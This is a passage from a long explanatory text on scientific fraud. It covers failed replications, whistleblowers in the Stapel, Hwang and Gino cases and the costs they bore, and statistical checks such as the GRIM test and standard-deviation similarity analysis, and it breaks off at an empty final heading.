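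True findings can also fail to replicate for reasons other than bad luck. Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, warn that researchers who repeat a study also make debatable choices about its design and analysis, and that these choices can produce a false negative. If such failures are common, a single failed replication is even weaker evidence of fabrication.

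Replication also fails to expose invented data when the fabricator guessed the result correctly, because other researchers can then confirm it. Martin Blume of the American Physical Society wondered why anyone would fabricate a spectacular result that others were bound to check, and suggested that such a person might be a "true believer" who hoped to get the credit when somebody else confirmed it.

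### The 2020 signing-first study

Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and Max Bazerman set out to build on the 2012 honesty paper, not to check it. They wanted to use signatures to make people more honest online. Some earlier results had been discouraging. A local authority in Britain, for example, had tested the signature's position on its forms and found no significant difference. But conditions in such trials are hard to control, so researchers did not give up on the idea.

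*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 people. In the first, 444 people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total. Higher totals earned more lottery tickets. Honest reports would average 13, but people who signed first reported an average of 14.76 and the others 14.48, so both groups cheated a little. In the next four studies, 4,115 people reported how many word puzzles they had solved. Some puzzles had no solution, so anyone who claimed to have solved more than the possible maximum was lying. Signing first made no difference in any of these four studies.

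The three researchers then invited all five of the 2012 paper's authors, including Gino and Ariely, to help repeat its first tax-form experiment, whose data Gino had handled. The original had 101 participants, and the replication had 1,235. In the original, people who signed at the top exaggerated their scores less, by 1.05 standard deviations. In the replication, the difference was about 0.04. Kristal and colleagues say they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.10. A standard two-sided calculation gives a figure nearer 0.16, still far below the original effect. They also calculated that the new data were 7.7 to 12.5 times as likely if signing first had no effect as under the alternative they tested.

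They suggested that the 2012 laboratory results were due to chance in small samples, poor supervision or some other problem in running the experiments. For the insurance experiment, they suggested failed randomisation rather than fabrication, even though the file they were describing contained the false mileages.

The journal asked whether the authors wanted to retract the 2012 paper. Bazerman later said that only he and Lisa Shu strongly favoured retracting it, and the group decided against it, BuzzFeed News reported. According to the blog post *A scandal in Tedhemia* (2021), NPR was still promoting the paper's finding after the replication had failed.

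Kristal and colleagues changed the outcome by posting the old data with their new paper. Anonymous researchers downloaded the insurance file and found signs of fabrication, and the 2012 paper was heading for retraction within 17 months of the replication. "The fabrication in this paper was discovered because the data were posted," Data Colada wrote. Nobody had tried to repeat the insurance experiment itself. A different experiment in the same paper had failed to replicate, which led its authors to look at the insurance results "with new eyes" and led to the release of the data. The posted data also included the tax-form data in which Data Colada later found rows out of order.

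Another failed replication of Ariely's work had much smaller consequences. In a well-known 2008 study, he reported that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. An outside team could not reproduce this result, but the journal did no more than attach a warning to the study in 2024.

### The 2026 deadlines study

Other researchers had published results that conflicted with Ariely and Wertenbroch's deadlines paper since 2011. In one experiment that year, Nicholas Burger, Gary Charness and John Lynham offered people $95 to log 75 hours of study over five weeks. About 40 per cent of those with weekly targets finished, compared with more than 60 per cent of those without. Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin also found in 2020 that deadlines made performance worse. But the tasks in these experiments were all-or-nothing, whereas Ariely and Wertenbroch had paid people for partial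 work, so anyone who trusted the 2002 paper could attribute the conflict to this difference.

Hyndman and Bisin therefore repeated the proofreading experiment as closely as they could. Ariely had told them in 2014 that he no longer had the instructions. They used the same online generator of mock postmodern prose and kept the three texts, the 100 errors in each and the three kinds of deadline. Participants entered their corrections on a website that made it hard to use a spelling checker. They earned 20 cents per error and lost $2 for each day they were late, twice the original rates, and received a $10 fee so that nobody could owe money.

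The first run, in early 2024, had 120 participants, and everyone in a session had the same kind of deadline. In the second, in early 2025, Hyndman and Bisin assigned 124 people to a kind of deadline individually. The April 2025 manuscript of *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* reports nearly identical results from the two runs. The table compares the second run with the original.

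| | Original experiment | 2025 run |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 124 |
| Handed in all three texts | 60 | 52 |
| F statistic for errors found | 19.08 | 0.18 |
| Variation explained by the deadlines | 40% | 0.3% |

With groups of this size, F would have to exceed about 3.07 to be significant. The deadlines did not significantly affect lateness or earnings either. The new data were still clear enough to show other relationships. People who found many errors in one text also found many in the others, with correlations of at least 0.79, and those who reported spending longer on a text found more errors in it.

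One of the original claims did hold up. About nine in ten participants who could set their own deadlines chose binding ones, although the only benefit was the added pressure. Wertenbroch points out that this fits other research on people's willingness to limit their own choices. A replication that tested only this claim would have counted as a success and made the paper look sounder than it was.

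Hyndman and Bisin discussed possible reasons for the failure: chance combined with journals' preference for positive results, a different population, unknown differences in procedure, and the 20 years and the pandemic since the original. They doubted that selective analysis was to blame, because the original analysis was simple. They did not suggest fabrication, although Hyndman told Retraction Watch he had developed "increasing concerns about the data" over the years. In their 2024 draft, they had described the strange patterns in the original file as "a further lack of robustness". Hyndman said they had wanted to correct the scientific record, not accuse anyone of fraud.

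*Psychological Science* published the replication on 15 July 2026. Simine Vazire, the journal's editor-in-chief, said that the replication alone "wasn't a basis for considering retraction or investigation". That was reasonable, because Hyndman and Bisin's finding that deadlines did not help in their experiment was compatible with an honest mistake in 2002.

The replication did, however, lead Uri and colleagues at the Data Colada blog to return to files they had left alone since 2023. They learned that the replication was about to appear, and read in a footnote that Ariely had refused permission to publish an analysis of the old data. They then analysed the files fully. The new experiment also gave them a benchmark for how real participants answer the same questions.

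The altered course grades were discovered almost by accident. Hyndman and Bisin considered the classroom experiment nearly impossible to replicate, and Uri and colleagues had not planned to examine it closely because the replication concerned the paper's other experiment. The journal retracted the paper seven weeks after the replication appeared. If Hyndman had not asked for the files in 2006, the replication would probably have cast doubt on the paper without leading to its retraction.

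### Whether replication worked in physics

Schön's case is the best argument that replication does help to expose fraud. Richard Friend, a Cambridge physicist who worked on organic materials, called replication the scientific community's best weapon against fraud. Many physicists had spent months wondering why they could not reproduce Schön's results, and had grown frustrated and uneasy well before anyone noticed the matching noise in his figures. Without those failures, they might have been readier to believe that he had merely sent a journal the wrong file.

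The arithmetic partly supports this. Failed replications are stronger evidence of fabrication in a field where honest false findings are rarer. Suppose that 90 per cent of findings are true, 8 per cent are honest mistakes and 2 per cent are fabricated. Repeated failures could then raise the chance that a finding was fabricated to almost 20 per cent, instead of 4 per cent. A duplication pattern 1,000 times likelier under fabrication would then raise it to about 99.6 per cent. These figures are also illustrative, but they show how earlier failed replications can make an innocent explanation less likely once direct evidence appears.

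The failed replications were slow to raise suspicion, though, and did not lead to an inquiry by themselves. Friend thought two years "an entirely reasonable length of time to suspend disbelief" in a major breakthrough, and Schön published most of his suspect papers within about that time. A scientist close to the research told Farrar that people inside Bell Labs had had doubts for months about how Schön was getting his results, but had little more than circumstantial evidence. The company announced an investigation only about a month after the matching curves came to light.

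Replication was more useful for testing whether any of the effects existed, which the investigators had left open. Jeong-O Lee, a postdoctoral researcher at Delft, and her colleagues recreated Schön's experiment with a layer one molecule thick, according to Delta. Semiconductor Digest's *Another nail in Schon’s research coffin* (2003) reported that attempts at Delft and IBM had produced no working transistors. Bell Labs had dismissed Schön more than five months before that report.

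## Junior researchers who raised the alarm and what it cost them

Junior researchers raised the alarm in three of the five cases. They depended on senior colleagues for a degree, a reference or a job, and this affected how long they waited to speak up and whom they told. None of the five investigations began with a failed replication.

### Three researchers at Tilburg

In spring 2010 a graduate student at Tilburg noticed anomalies in three experiments that Stapel had supposedly run for him. He asked for the raw data, and Stapel said he no longer had them. The journalist Yudhijit Bhattacharjee told the story in the New York Times Magazine in 2013, and Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists* quotes passages from his account. Later in 2010, shortly after Stapel became dean, the student was at the university gym with a young, recently hired professor and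 mentioned his concerns to him.

The professor began attending Stapel's lab meetings. In his experience about half of all studies fail, even for the best researchers, but he could not remember one of Stapel's failing. He proposed a joint project so he could examine one of Stapel's data sets closely. They designed studies to test whether reminding people of the financial crisis makes them more generous, and in early February 2011 Stapel announced that everything had worked. The professor found inconsistencies in the data that confirmed his suspicions. He consulted a senior colleague in the United States, who told him he need not feel obliged to report what he had found.

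The student persisted, and a second graduate student joined him. That spring she went through data sets that Stapel had given to students and postdocs over several years. In one, two rows were nearly identical, as if copied and pasted. She could compare many files, while Stapel's other collaborators normally saw only their own.

The informants also spoke anonymously to the newspaper de Volkskrant, in an interview that Univers' *Informers in the Stapel case speak out* summarises. In a study supposedly done at a high school, some of the pupils were 19. When the researchers asked about this, Stapel replied that the study had probably taken place at a university. One of the researchers then calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing. They expected more than 0.9 and got 0.45.

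For k questions whose answers have an average correlation of r, standardised alpha is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With ten questions, an alpha of 0.9 requires an average correlation of about 0.47, while 0.45 requires about 0.08. Someone who invents the answers to each question separately will easily produce an alpha that low, but so will a badly written questionnaire. The researchers therefore checked more of Stapel's experiments before they acted.

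The students planned to tell Marcel Zeelenberg, the head of department, but he was Stapel's friend. One of them tested his reaction by describing an invented case of a professor's fraud as if it were real. "They should hang him from the highest tree," Zeelenberg answered, according to the student. They still waited for a conference in London at the end of the summer, so that Zeelenberg could not go straight to Stapel. They told him there in a dormitory after dinner, about 16 months after the first student had noticed the anomalies.

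The three have stayed anonymous, so there is no public record of what happened to their careers. The rector praised them, and the university acted on their report within days. But two years after Stapel's confession, the student and the young professor still feared for their careers, so they asked Bhattacharjee not to name them.

Exposing Stapel also hurt junior researchers who had reported nothing. The Levelt Committee found that his doctoral students and other co-authors had trouble extending temporary contracts and applying for grants, and that some faced a potentially lasting stigma. One student called off her thesis defence, planned for 7 October 2011, as soon as she heard about the fraud. Anyone who reported him therefore risked discrediting their friends' work, and possibly their own.

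### The earlier warnings about Stapel

Three other young researchers and two professors had doubted Stapel's data earlier, without result. According to the committee, psychology staff received two reports in 2010 and 2011 and did not follow them up, perhaps because Stapel seemed almost untouchable. Years before, people at Groningen other than his closest colleagues had talked about his unusual handling of data.

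The committee partly blamed the complaints procedure. Dutch national rules called for an independent confidential adviser and barred members of a university's board from the role. At Tilburg the adviser was the rector, one of the most powerful people in the university, and the university's board had strongly supported Stapel. A student without firm proof was unlikely to go to him. The alternative was to tell a professor and hope the professor was not too close to Stapel. The committee recommended appointing an independent adviser and adopting rules to protect people who report misconduct.

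The committee concluded that the six young researchers had shown more courage, alertness and detective skill than the professors. But it also found that no university official had had evidence compelling enough that they should have opened a formal case. That standard is generous to the officials, because Stapel was exposed within days once the rector asked to visit a school. Someone with authority could have asked the same after the first warning, and an honest researcher could have met the request in an afternoon.

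### Ryu Young-joon

Ryu Young-joon, a physician, had led the cloning team in Hwang's laboratory and written the first draft of the 2004 paper, on which he was second author. He had left to train as a neurosurgeon by the time the 2005 paper appeared. In *Cloning whistle-blower* (2014), an Associated Press interview, he says he did not believe the 2005 paper because Hwang claimed to have solved in less than a year the 2004 paper's two problems, the number of eggs and the uncertain origin of the cell line, although key researchers had left.

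Outsiders could read about both problems in the 2004 paper, but few knew who had left the laboratory or how hard the work had been. Ryu's doubts also began earlier. In *Whistleblower recalls price paid for revealing Hwang Woo-suk's scientific misconduct* (Kang, 2023), he says that Hwang had previously announced a cloned cow without publishing a paper about it. He says everyone on the team knew something was wrong and nobody dared confront Hwang. Researchers needed a letter of recommendation to get another job, and to get the letter they had to deliver the results Hwang wanted.

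Ryu at first hoped that someone else would come forward. He changed his mind when he heard that Hwang's treatment was about to be tried on a paralysed ten-year-old boy, because he thought it might kill him. He phoned several professors at Hwang's laboratory, who ignored him. Friends warned him that it would be almost impossible to prove fraud by someone so powerful. The night before he emailed the television programme PD Notebook, he wrote in his journal that he expected to lose his job, his patients, his income and his career.

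Ryu sent the email in June 2005, a few weeks after the paper came out. According to the Los Angeles Times, he then met the producer after hours in a locked, empty office at his hospital. He could explain why the claims were implausible and where to look, but the reporters still had to investigate for months and have cells tested. In a 2023 Netflix documentary, Hwang claimed that Ryu was already in touch with the journalists in March, before the paper appeared. Ryu denies this, and the newspaper's February 2006 account also dates his email to June.

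Someone leaked Ryu's identity, and he left his hospital that December. Accounts of his departure differ. An executive at the broadcaster said Ryu's superiors could not stand the pressure and were about to force him out. The head of the hospital said Ryu had stopped coming to work, probably because of stress and constant calls from the public and the press. Ryu told Kang that he took leave and that the hospital then rejected his plan to return. All three accounts may be partly true, since harassment can stop someone from working even if his employer does not dismiss him.

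Ryu and his family went into hiding for six months, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Protection for whistle-blowers*. Hwang accused him and other junior researchers of making the fake clones. Ryu did not find another job until 2007, when he gave up neurosurgery and started over as a pathology trainee. He later earned a doctorate in bioethics, and in 2013 he joined Kangwon National University Hospital, where he became a professor.

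Ryu's career recovered, but the harassment did not end with the scandal. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, he kept quiet about his role for eight years, until he spoke out in a blog post in December 2013 and an interview with *Nature*, which brought him both support and abuse. The threatening calls resumed in 2014 after the release of a film about the case. By 2023 he had asked the hospital to remove the telephone from his office.

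The journalists suffered too. Hwang's supporters circulated a photograph of the producer, Han Hak-soo, with his wife and four-year-old child, and one message beside it read "Let's kill those three!" Ryu later asked Han whether he could report a story like that again, and Han gave no clear answer.

### Zoé Ziani

Zoé Ziani had never worked with Gino. She was writing a doctoral thesis on professional networking, and her adviser wanted her to build on a 2014 paper by Casciaro, Gino and Kouchaki, which reported that networking can make people feel physically dirty. The award-winning paper was a standard reference in the field. Journals have retracted a 2020 paper by the same three authors on the same subject, but not the 2014 paper.

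The blog post *A Post Mortem on the Gino Case* (2025) quotes much of Ziani's statement about her experience. She found the paper's effect implausible, but at first she assumed that the authors had picked the results that worked, not that they had committed fraud. For more than a year, her adviser insisted that she use the paper anyway. When Ziani raised her doubts in 2018, at the end of her third year, the adviser dismissed them and implied that she was making very serious accusations.

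Ziani kept reading and changed her mind, partly because the main result was too strong for her first explanation. If there is no real effect, a researcher who tries 20 independent analyses has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. The chance of getting one below 0.001 is 2 per cent, and the chance of getting one below one in a million is 0.002 per cent. Picking the best analysis can therefore easily produce a weak "significant" result, but hardly ever an extremely strong one. A real effect could also produce a result that strong, so she still had to find out whether this one was real.

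She repeated the first study with the original materials and did not find the effect. She also found serious anomalies in the original data, which she could now compare with her own. According to the blog post, someone who looks hard enough can find errors even in the data of sound studies. The comparison was therefore more useful than a list of oddities, because her data contained real people's answers to the same questions.

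Ziani included her criticism in her thesis. She says the three members of her committee never discussed its content but repeatedly told her that criticism of a published paper did not belong in a dissertation. After her defence, two of them refused to sign off until she had removed every trace of it. The UCLA Faculty Association's *And Yet More on Data Manipulation Affair* (2023) quotes her as saying she was "terrified that they would not allow me to graduate". She submitted what she calls a "censored" version and planned to publish the full one later.

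This is only Ziani's side. Even if her advisers thought that the critique weakened her thesis or would hurt her chances of a job, they could have asked her to improve the argument, and they had little reason to demand its complete removal. Her case also shows that a student can face consequences long before she accuses anyone of misconduct. In 2018 she was only questioning whether a result was reliable.

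Ziani took her evidence outside her university and, with other researchers, worked with the Data Colada bloggers, who alerted Harvard in 2021, about three years after she first spoke to her adviser. She says there is overwhelming evidence of fabricated data in several papers whose data Gino was responsible for, but she does not claim that Gino committed fraud.

### When established researchers came forward

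In Schön's case, by contrast, two outside professors, Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen, assembled the decisive evidence in weeks rather than years, after researchers at Bell Labs passed along the first pair of matching curves. Neither professor depended on Schön or Bell Labs for a job, and anyone with access to the journals could check their evidence.

Other evidence came from people with secure positions. Adam Grant was a well-known professor when he gave Data Colada the files from his paper with Gino. Kyle Hyndman received Ariely's files as a doctoral student but didn't pass them on until 17 years later, and Data Colada notes that he is now a full professor. Junior researchers were more important at Tilburg and in Seoul because the evidence there was inside the laboratory, in unpublished files or in what people knew about the work.

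### Lawsuits and threats against outsiders

Data sleuths have no supervisor to fear, but the people they write about can sue them. In August 2023 Gino sued Harvard and the three researchers who run the blog Data Colada for $25 million, accusing the bloggers of defamation and of conspiring with the university. The Harvard Crimson reported that by September supporters had given more than $330,000 for the bloggers' legal defence.

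In a post about the case, Data Colada explained that its defence depended on the difference between fact and opinion. It had published the data and its analysis, and argued that its conclusion that someone had altered the data was an opinion based on those facts. If the court disagreed, it would then have to decide whether Gino was a public figure. If she was, she would have to prove that Data Colada knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Otherwise, she would only have to prove negligence.

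On 11 September 2024, Judge Joun dismissed Gino's defamation claims against both Harvard and the bloggers because she had not made a plausible case, according to *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada* (Byrne, 2024). He dismissed every claim against the bloggers, which relieved academics who had feared that the lawsuit would discourage others from criticising research, The Harvard Crimson reported. He was ruling on whether the suit could proceed and did not decide who altered the data.

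After the bloggers won, they asked Joun to make Gino pay their legal bills, and in July 2025 he refused. Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins a Round in Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025) reports that he considered her defamation claims weak but was not convinced that she had sued in bad faith. A critic in the United States can therefore have a weak claim thrown out after 13 months and still have to pay the legal bills. The bloggers, three well-known professors, could raise the money from colleagues, but a doctoral student could not count on that.

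The risk of being sued is a good reason for junior collaborators to stay anonymous. In June 2023, before Gino sued them, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) wrote in *Data Falsificada (Part 4)* that their early-career collaborators had chosen to remain anonymous. Gino did not sue the collaborators. Ziani's role became public that September, while Gino's claims against the bloggers were still pending.

People who expose fabrication can face threats as well as lawsuits. Simonsohn (2024) recounts in *The Impersonator* that in January 2019 the bloggers planned to publish evidence of fabrication in another researcher's paper. The day before the post was due, they received an email they took to be a potential death threat. After talking to the police, the FBI and their families, they put the post aside and did not publish it until June 2024.

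### What a survey of whistleblowers found

These accounts come from people whose warnings eventually succeeded, and the worst stories are the most likely to attract reporters. Surveys can include less famous cases but have their own biases. Peter van der Velden of Tilburg University and his colleagues studied 27 Dutch whistleblowers from organisations of any kind, not just universities. About 80 per cent reported very negative effects on their work and income, and almost half on their family life, according to Medical Xpress' *Whistleblowers often suffer from severe psychological problems* (2018). About 45 per cent had clinical levels of problems such as anxiety or depression. Impact Magazine (2018) adds that serious psychological complaints were six times as common as among people of similar age and background.

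Forty-five per cent of 27 people is about 12. Even if the 27 had been a random sample of all Dutch whistleblowers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 63 per cent. But all of them had gone to an inspectorate, the media or another outside body after their internal complaints had no effect. The sample therefore left out people whose employers listened to them, who have probably suffered less.

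Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. Suppose reporting misconduct seriously harms 40 of every 100 people who do it, and 60 per cent of those harmed answer a survey but only 20 per cent of the others do. The survey would get 24 answers from people who were harmed and 12 from people who were not, so the measured rate of harm would be 67 per cent instead of 40. A survey could also understate the rate if the people worst affected cannot bear to take part.

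The survey fits Ryu's case much better than that of the three Tilburg researchers. Ryu went to a broadcaster after professors ignored his calls, then lost his job and income. The Tilburg researchers would not have qualified for the survey, because their head of department took their complaint to the rector and the university acted on it.

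## Believable results and the warning signs colleagues missed

Most scientists who read Schön's or Stapel's papers knew nothing about how the two men had obtained their data, so they could only judge whether the findings made sense. The findings usually did, because both men reported what their fields already expected.

### Results the field was waiting for

Goodstein, who taught research ethics at the California Institute of Technology, found that in every misconduct case he studied, the scientist was under career pressure, worked in a field where nobody expected repeat experiments to agree precisely, and believed he already knew the right answer. On this view, a fabricator wants to add a truth to the literature without doing the experiment properly. Goodstein thought Schön fitted the pattern because Schön still predicted that others would reproduce his effects. Someone who knew the effects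 were false might have said the same, so this is weak evidence of what Schön believed. But his results certainly matched other people's hopes, and Goodstein wrote that he seemed able to "grab every Holy Grail in the business".

Schön's work on carbon-60 shows how fabricated results could seem believable. Physicists already knew that carbon-60 becomes a superconductor when mixed with certain metals, and that it does so at higher temperatures when its molecules are further apart. In 2001 Schön reported that he had spread the molecules apart with another chemical and raised the superconducting temperature from 52 to 117 kelvin. The jump was sensationally large, but existing theory predicted an increase. According to Eugenie Reich, he also listened to colleagues' ideas about what his devices should do and later produced data to match. Those colleagues had little reason to doubt experiments that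 seemed to confirm their ideas.

Stapel's findings looked surprising in newspapers, but many social psychologists thought they followed from familiar theories about how small cues affect people. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees found that he and his collaborators worked out their predictions first, and that he then fabricated data in which the predictions largely came true. The young professor who investigated him at Tilburg estimated that half of all honest experiments fail. At that rate, ten successes in a row should happen about once in 1,000 tries. People in Stapel's department could have noticed such a run, but readers could not, because journals published few failed experiments and an honest researcher's record looked almost as good in print.

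Colleagues did say that Stapel's data were "too good to be true", but the Levelt Committee's interim report said they usually meant it as a compliment, according to Times Higher Education. People who failed to repeat his results blamed their own lack of skill. His reputation made that explanation easier to believe. The Oxford psychologist Miles Hewstone told Scientific American that somebody had called Stapel a "wunderkind".

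### What the files showed and what readers could see

The committees had data files for about half of Stapel's publications, while journal referees had only the manuscripts. The table separates the oddities that could be found only with a data file from those that careful readers could have found without one. It also gives a possible explanation other than fabrication for each oddity.

| Oddity | Where it was visible | Another possible explanation |
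|---|---|---|
| Answers copied from one experiment to another | Data files | Someone merged the wrong files |
| No missing answers on handwritten questionnaires | Data files | Someone removed incomplete forms |
| Everyone in one group at the top of the scale, everyone in the other at the bottom | Data files, sometimes the printed averages and standard deviations | An extremely strong treatment |
| Identical averages in separate experiments | Published papers | A copying error in a table |
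| Up to 95 per cent of the variation explained | Published papers | Leaving out people who did not fit the hypothesis |
| 24 tests in a row with F below 1 | Published papers | Selective reporting |
| Impossible averages or standard deviations | Published papers | A wrong number of participants |
| Test results that did not match their p-values or the number of participants | Published papers | A typing error or unreported exclusions |

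Readers could also compare the size of an effect with the reliability of the measure. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, about 30 per cent of the variation in its scores is measurement error. The treatment cannot cause random error, so it should explain at most about 70 per cent of the variation. A paper that reports 85 per cent has a problem, although the authors may have underestimated the reliability.

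Stapel claimed to have run studies in railway stations, on trains and with judges, and the committees thought some of these would have been very difficult in practice. Even a referee who knew no statistics could have asked how he ran them.

The published papers contained plenty of warning signs, but few were obvious. To spot the others, a referee had to calculate a limit or compare several tables, and referees usually saw only one of the papers. The signs were also easier to see for someone who already knew that something was wrong.

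### The dispute over social psychology

The committees thought colleagues should have noticed more. They blamed a research culture in which "from the bottom to the top there was a general neglect" of scientific standards, as quoted in a letter to Times Higher Education. They made the same criticism of journal editors and referees.

The committees' examples went well beyond Stapel's invented data. According to the extracts in Error Statistics' *some statistical dirty laundry* (2013), researchers had dropped a third experimental group without mentioning it, combined experiments selectively until the result was significant, and removed unusual participants only when the result was not significant. Interviewees told the committees that referees encouraged some of this. The British Psychological Society's *News, February 2013* (2013) reports that some referees had asked authors to leave out experiments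 with negative results, or to add pilot studies after the fact.

Researchers can legitimately try out measures and keep the ones that work. *Hoe nu verder* (2012), an opinion piece in the Leiden University newspaper Mare, explains that this becomes sloppy science when they leave this stage out of their papers or treat its results as conclusive. Such omissions also help fabricators, because if honest researchers tidy their papers until every experiment succeeds, a paper with invented data and no failures looks normal.

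Wolfgang Stroebe replied in *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"* that referees in every field miss fraud. Stroebe, an emeritus professor of social psychology at Utrecht, had examined 40 major fraud cases with Tom Postmes and Russell Spears. Few of the cases were in psychology, and referees had discovered hardly any of the 40. Referees at the New England Journal of Medicine had passed a paper by the cardiologist John Darsee with a family tree that showed a 17-year-old father with an eight-year-old child. Referees had also passed Schön's nearly identical graphs, and nobody concluded that physics was a sloppy science.

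Stroebe gave three reasons why referees miss fraud: it is rare, so they do not look for it; they see a fabricator's papers one at a time; and fabricators usually predict plausible effects. The committees already knew that much of Stapel's work was fraudulent, and Stroebe accused them of hindsight bias, the tendency to think something was obvious once one knows the answer. He called their statements about the field "slanderous" and suggested that they apologise.

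The European Association of Social Psychology made a similar complaint, saying the report looked like an example of the verification bias it criticised. The British Psychological Society's social psychology section welcomed the investigation of Stapel but saw no reason to think its field had more fraud than others or was worse at detecting it.

In their only reply, Levelt and his fellow chairs pointed out that the critics had not disputed the facts. Seventy co-authors, many referees and the examiners of 18 doctoral theses had raised no suspicion of fraud, although many of the methodological faults were obvious in the published papers. The chairs repeated that Stapel's publications were not representative of social psychology. They conceded that a comparison with other sciences would very probably have found the same problems there, but said that making one was not part of their assignment.

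That concession settles part of the dispute, because without a comparison the committees could not show that social psychology was unusually careless. Stroebe was right to call the committees inconsistent, because they said they could make no statement about the field and then criticised "certain aspects of the discipline".

The charge of hindsight is convincing for large effects and suspiciously similar averages, which become much more telling once someone suspects fraud. It is less convincing for impossible averages and unreported exclusions, which are faults whether or not the author is honest. The committees could have tested the charge by giving their statisticians a mix of Stapel's and other people's papers, with the names removed, and counting how many of each they flagged.

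Even if other fields are equally careless, that does little to excuse social psychology. American psychologists and Dutch researchers admitted questionable practices in surveys, which suggests that such habits were common well beyond Stapel's circle and his field. Both sides were therefore partly right, because standards were poor, but not only in social psychology.

Spears, one of Stroebe's co-authors on the study Stroebe relied on, had also written a 1996 paper with Stapel in which the Amsterdam committee found evidence of fraud. Spears was therefore among the colleagues the committees criticised, though they found no sign that any co-author had knowingly taken part. His work with Stapel does not affect the evidence from the 40 cases.

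### The GRIM test: averages that cannot exist

Referees can run the same check on every paper without relying on hindsight. The simplest is the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017. It requires only a reported average and the number of people who answered.

Suppose 20 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper gives their average as 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives 69/20 = 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No total gives 3.47, so something in the paper is wrong.

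The possible averages of n answers are 1/n apart. If a paper reports averages to two decimal places and n is below 100, only n of the 100 two-digit endings can occur. With 20 people, a wrong average with a random ending therefore has an 80 per cent chance of failing the test. With 50 people, the chance is 50 per cent. With 100 or more, every two-decimal average is possible, so the test cannot detect anything.

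The test assumes that each answer is a whole number and that the paper gives the right number of answers. These assumptions are easy to get wrong, and *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) discusses misuses of the test in journal debates and on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers. In the example above, one person may have skipped the question. Nineteen answers totaling 66 average 3.47, so the only mistake would be failing to report the skipped answer.

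Each person's "answer" may also be an average of their responses to several questions. If each of the 20 people answered three questions, there are 60 answers, and 208/60 rounds to 3.47. Half marks, weighted averages and typing errors can cause failures too. Some averages fail by only 0.01 because the author cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. A failed GRIM test is therefore a reason to ask for the data, and a stronger one when several failures can't be explained by any plausible number of participants.

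Computers can now do much of this checking. In a 2025 thesis at Leiden, Pleunes used AI to extract from papers the numbers needed for GRIM and for statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values. In one set of articles, the new version of statcheck found 98.4 per cent of the test results. Checking thousands of papers will also turn up many innocent errors, so someone still has to work out whether the test applies.

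### Standard deviations that are too alike

Invented numbers can pass the GRIM test and still vary too little. People underestimate how much results vary by chance. Four coin tosses come up all heads or all tails 12.5 per cent of the time, but people asked to imagine four tosses almost never imagine either result. Someone inventing data for several groups may likewise make the groups too similar.

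In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) used this to examine a 2011 paper by the psychologist Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, which claimed that people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, participants walked up to a theatre stage, walked down to the orchestra pit or stayed where they were. They then poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. Those on the stage poured 39.74 grams on average and those in the pit 85.74. The averages of the three groups of 15 were far apart, but their standard deviations, which measure how much individuals differ within a group, were nearly the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

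Even if the amounts varied equally in all three situations, the standard deviations from samples this small should differ more than these did. The expected random error in a standard deviation is roughly the standard deviation divided by √(2n), which here is 25.11/√30, or 4.58 grams. The three printed standard deviations had a standard deviation of only 0.54 grams.

Simonsohn then simulated the experiment. For each group, a computer drew 15 random numbers from a bell curve with that group's average and a standard deviation of 25.11. It calculated the three standard deviations, measured how far apart they were, and repeated this 100,000 times. The simulated standard deviations were as close together as the published ones in only 1.3 per cent of the simulations. A quick approximation for three groups, 1 − exp(−(0.54/4.58)²), gives nearly the same answer, 1.4 per cent. Using the same true standard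 deviation for all three groups favoured the authors, because any true difference between the groups would have made such similar results less likely.

One result at 1.3 per cent proves little. Simonsohn combined three experiments from the paper, and only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had standard deviations that similar. But he had tested the paper because it looked odd, and screening 10,000 honest papers would typically turn up one or two with standard deviations as similar by chance. He therefore looked at Sanna's other work. For a 2003 paper, the chance of such similarity was less than 1 in 58 billion. He also compared 17 sets of results from Sanna's papers with 39 from other researchers. By his threshold, all 17 of Sanna's were unusually similar, compared with four of the 39.

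He used the same method on a paper by Dirk Smeesters of Erasmus University Rotterdam and found that the averages, rather than the standard deviations, were too alike. The paper's 169 participants had answered 20 general knowledge questions. Smeesters and a junior colleague predicted high scores in six groups and low scores in the other six. The six high averages all fell between 11.43 and 12.07, and the six low ones between 9.07 and 9.78. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages that close together.

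Similar standard deviations across groups can have innocent causes. An author may have reported one overall standard deviation for every group by mistake, or rescaled the scores so that every group had the same spread. The same people may have taken part in every condition, so the groups were not independent. The answers may also follow a pattern that produces similar standard deviations, as when half of each group answers 1 and the other half 7.

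The raw data can rule out several of these explanations. Simonsohn obtained the files for both papers and found no reporting errors. He repeated the simulations by drawing from the actual scores instead of a bell curve, and the papers' results were still extremely unlikely. Smeesters told a university committee that he might have miscoded two questions and had excluded inattentive participants. Simonsohn showed that miscoding would add noise and that neither explanation could make the averages more alike.

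Data from another of Smeesters's papers were even stranger. Participants said how much they would pay for each of two nearly identical t-shirts. People who offered more for one tended to offer less for the other, with a correlation of −0.67. When Simonsohn asked new participants about the same shirts, the correlation was 0.80. Round numbers in Smeesters's data were also no more common than chance would produce, as in Ariely's insurance data.

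Simonsohn's analyses led two universities to investigate two researchers, both of whom resigned. His 2012 draft calls the cases fraud, while the abstract of the published version, *Just Post It*, calls them "suspected fraud". The more careful wording is better, because a simulation cannot show who produced the numbers. He had also found a few suspicious papers whose authors' other work looked normal. Those could be coincidences, or a research assistant might have tampered with the data.

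### What the arithmetic misses

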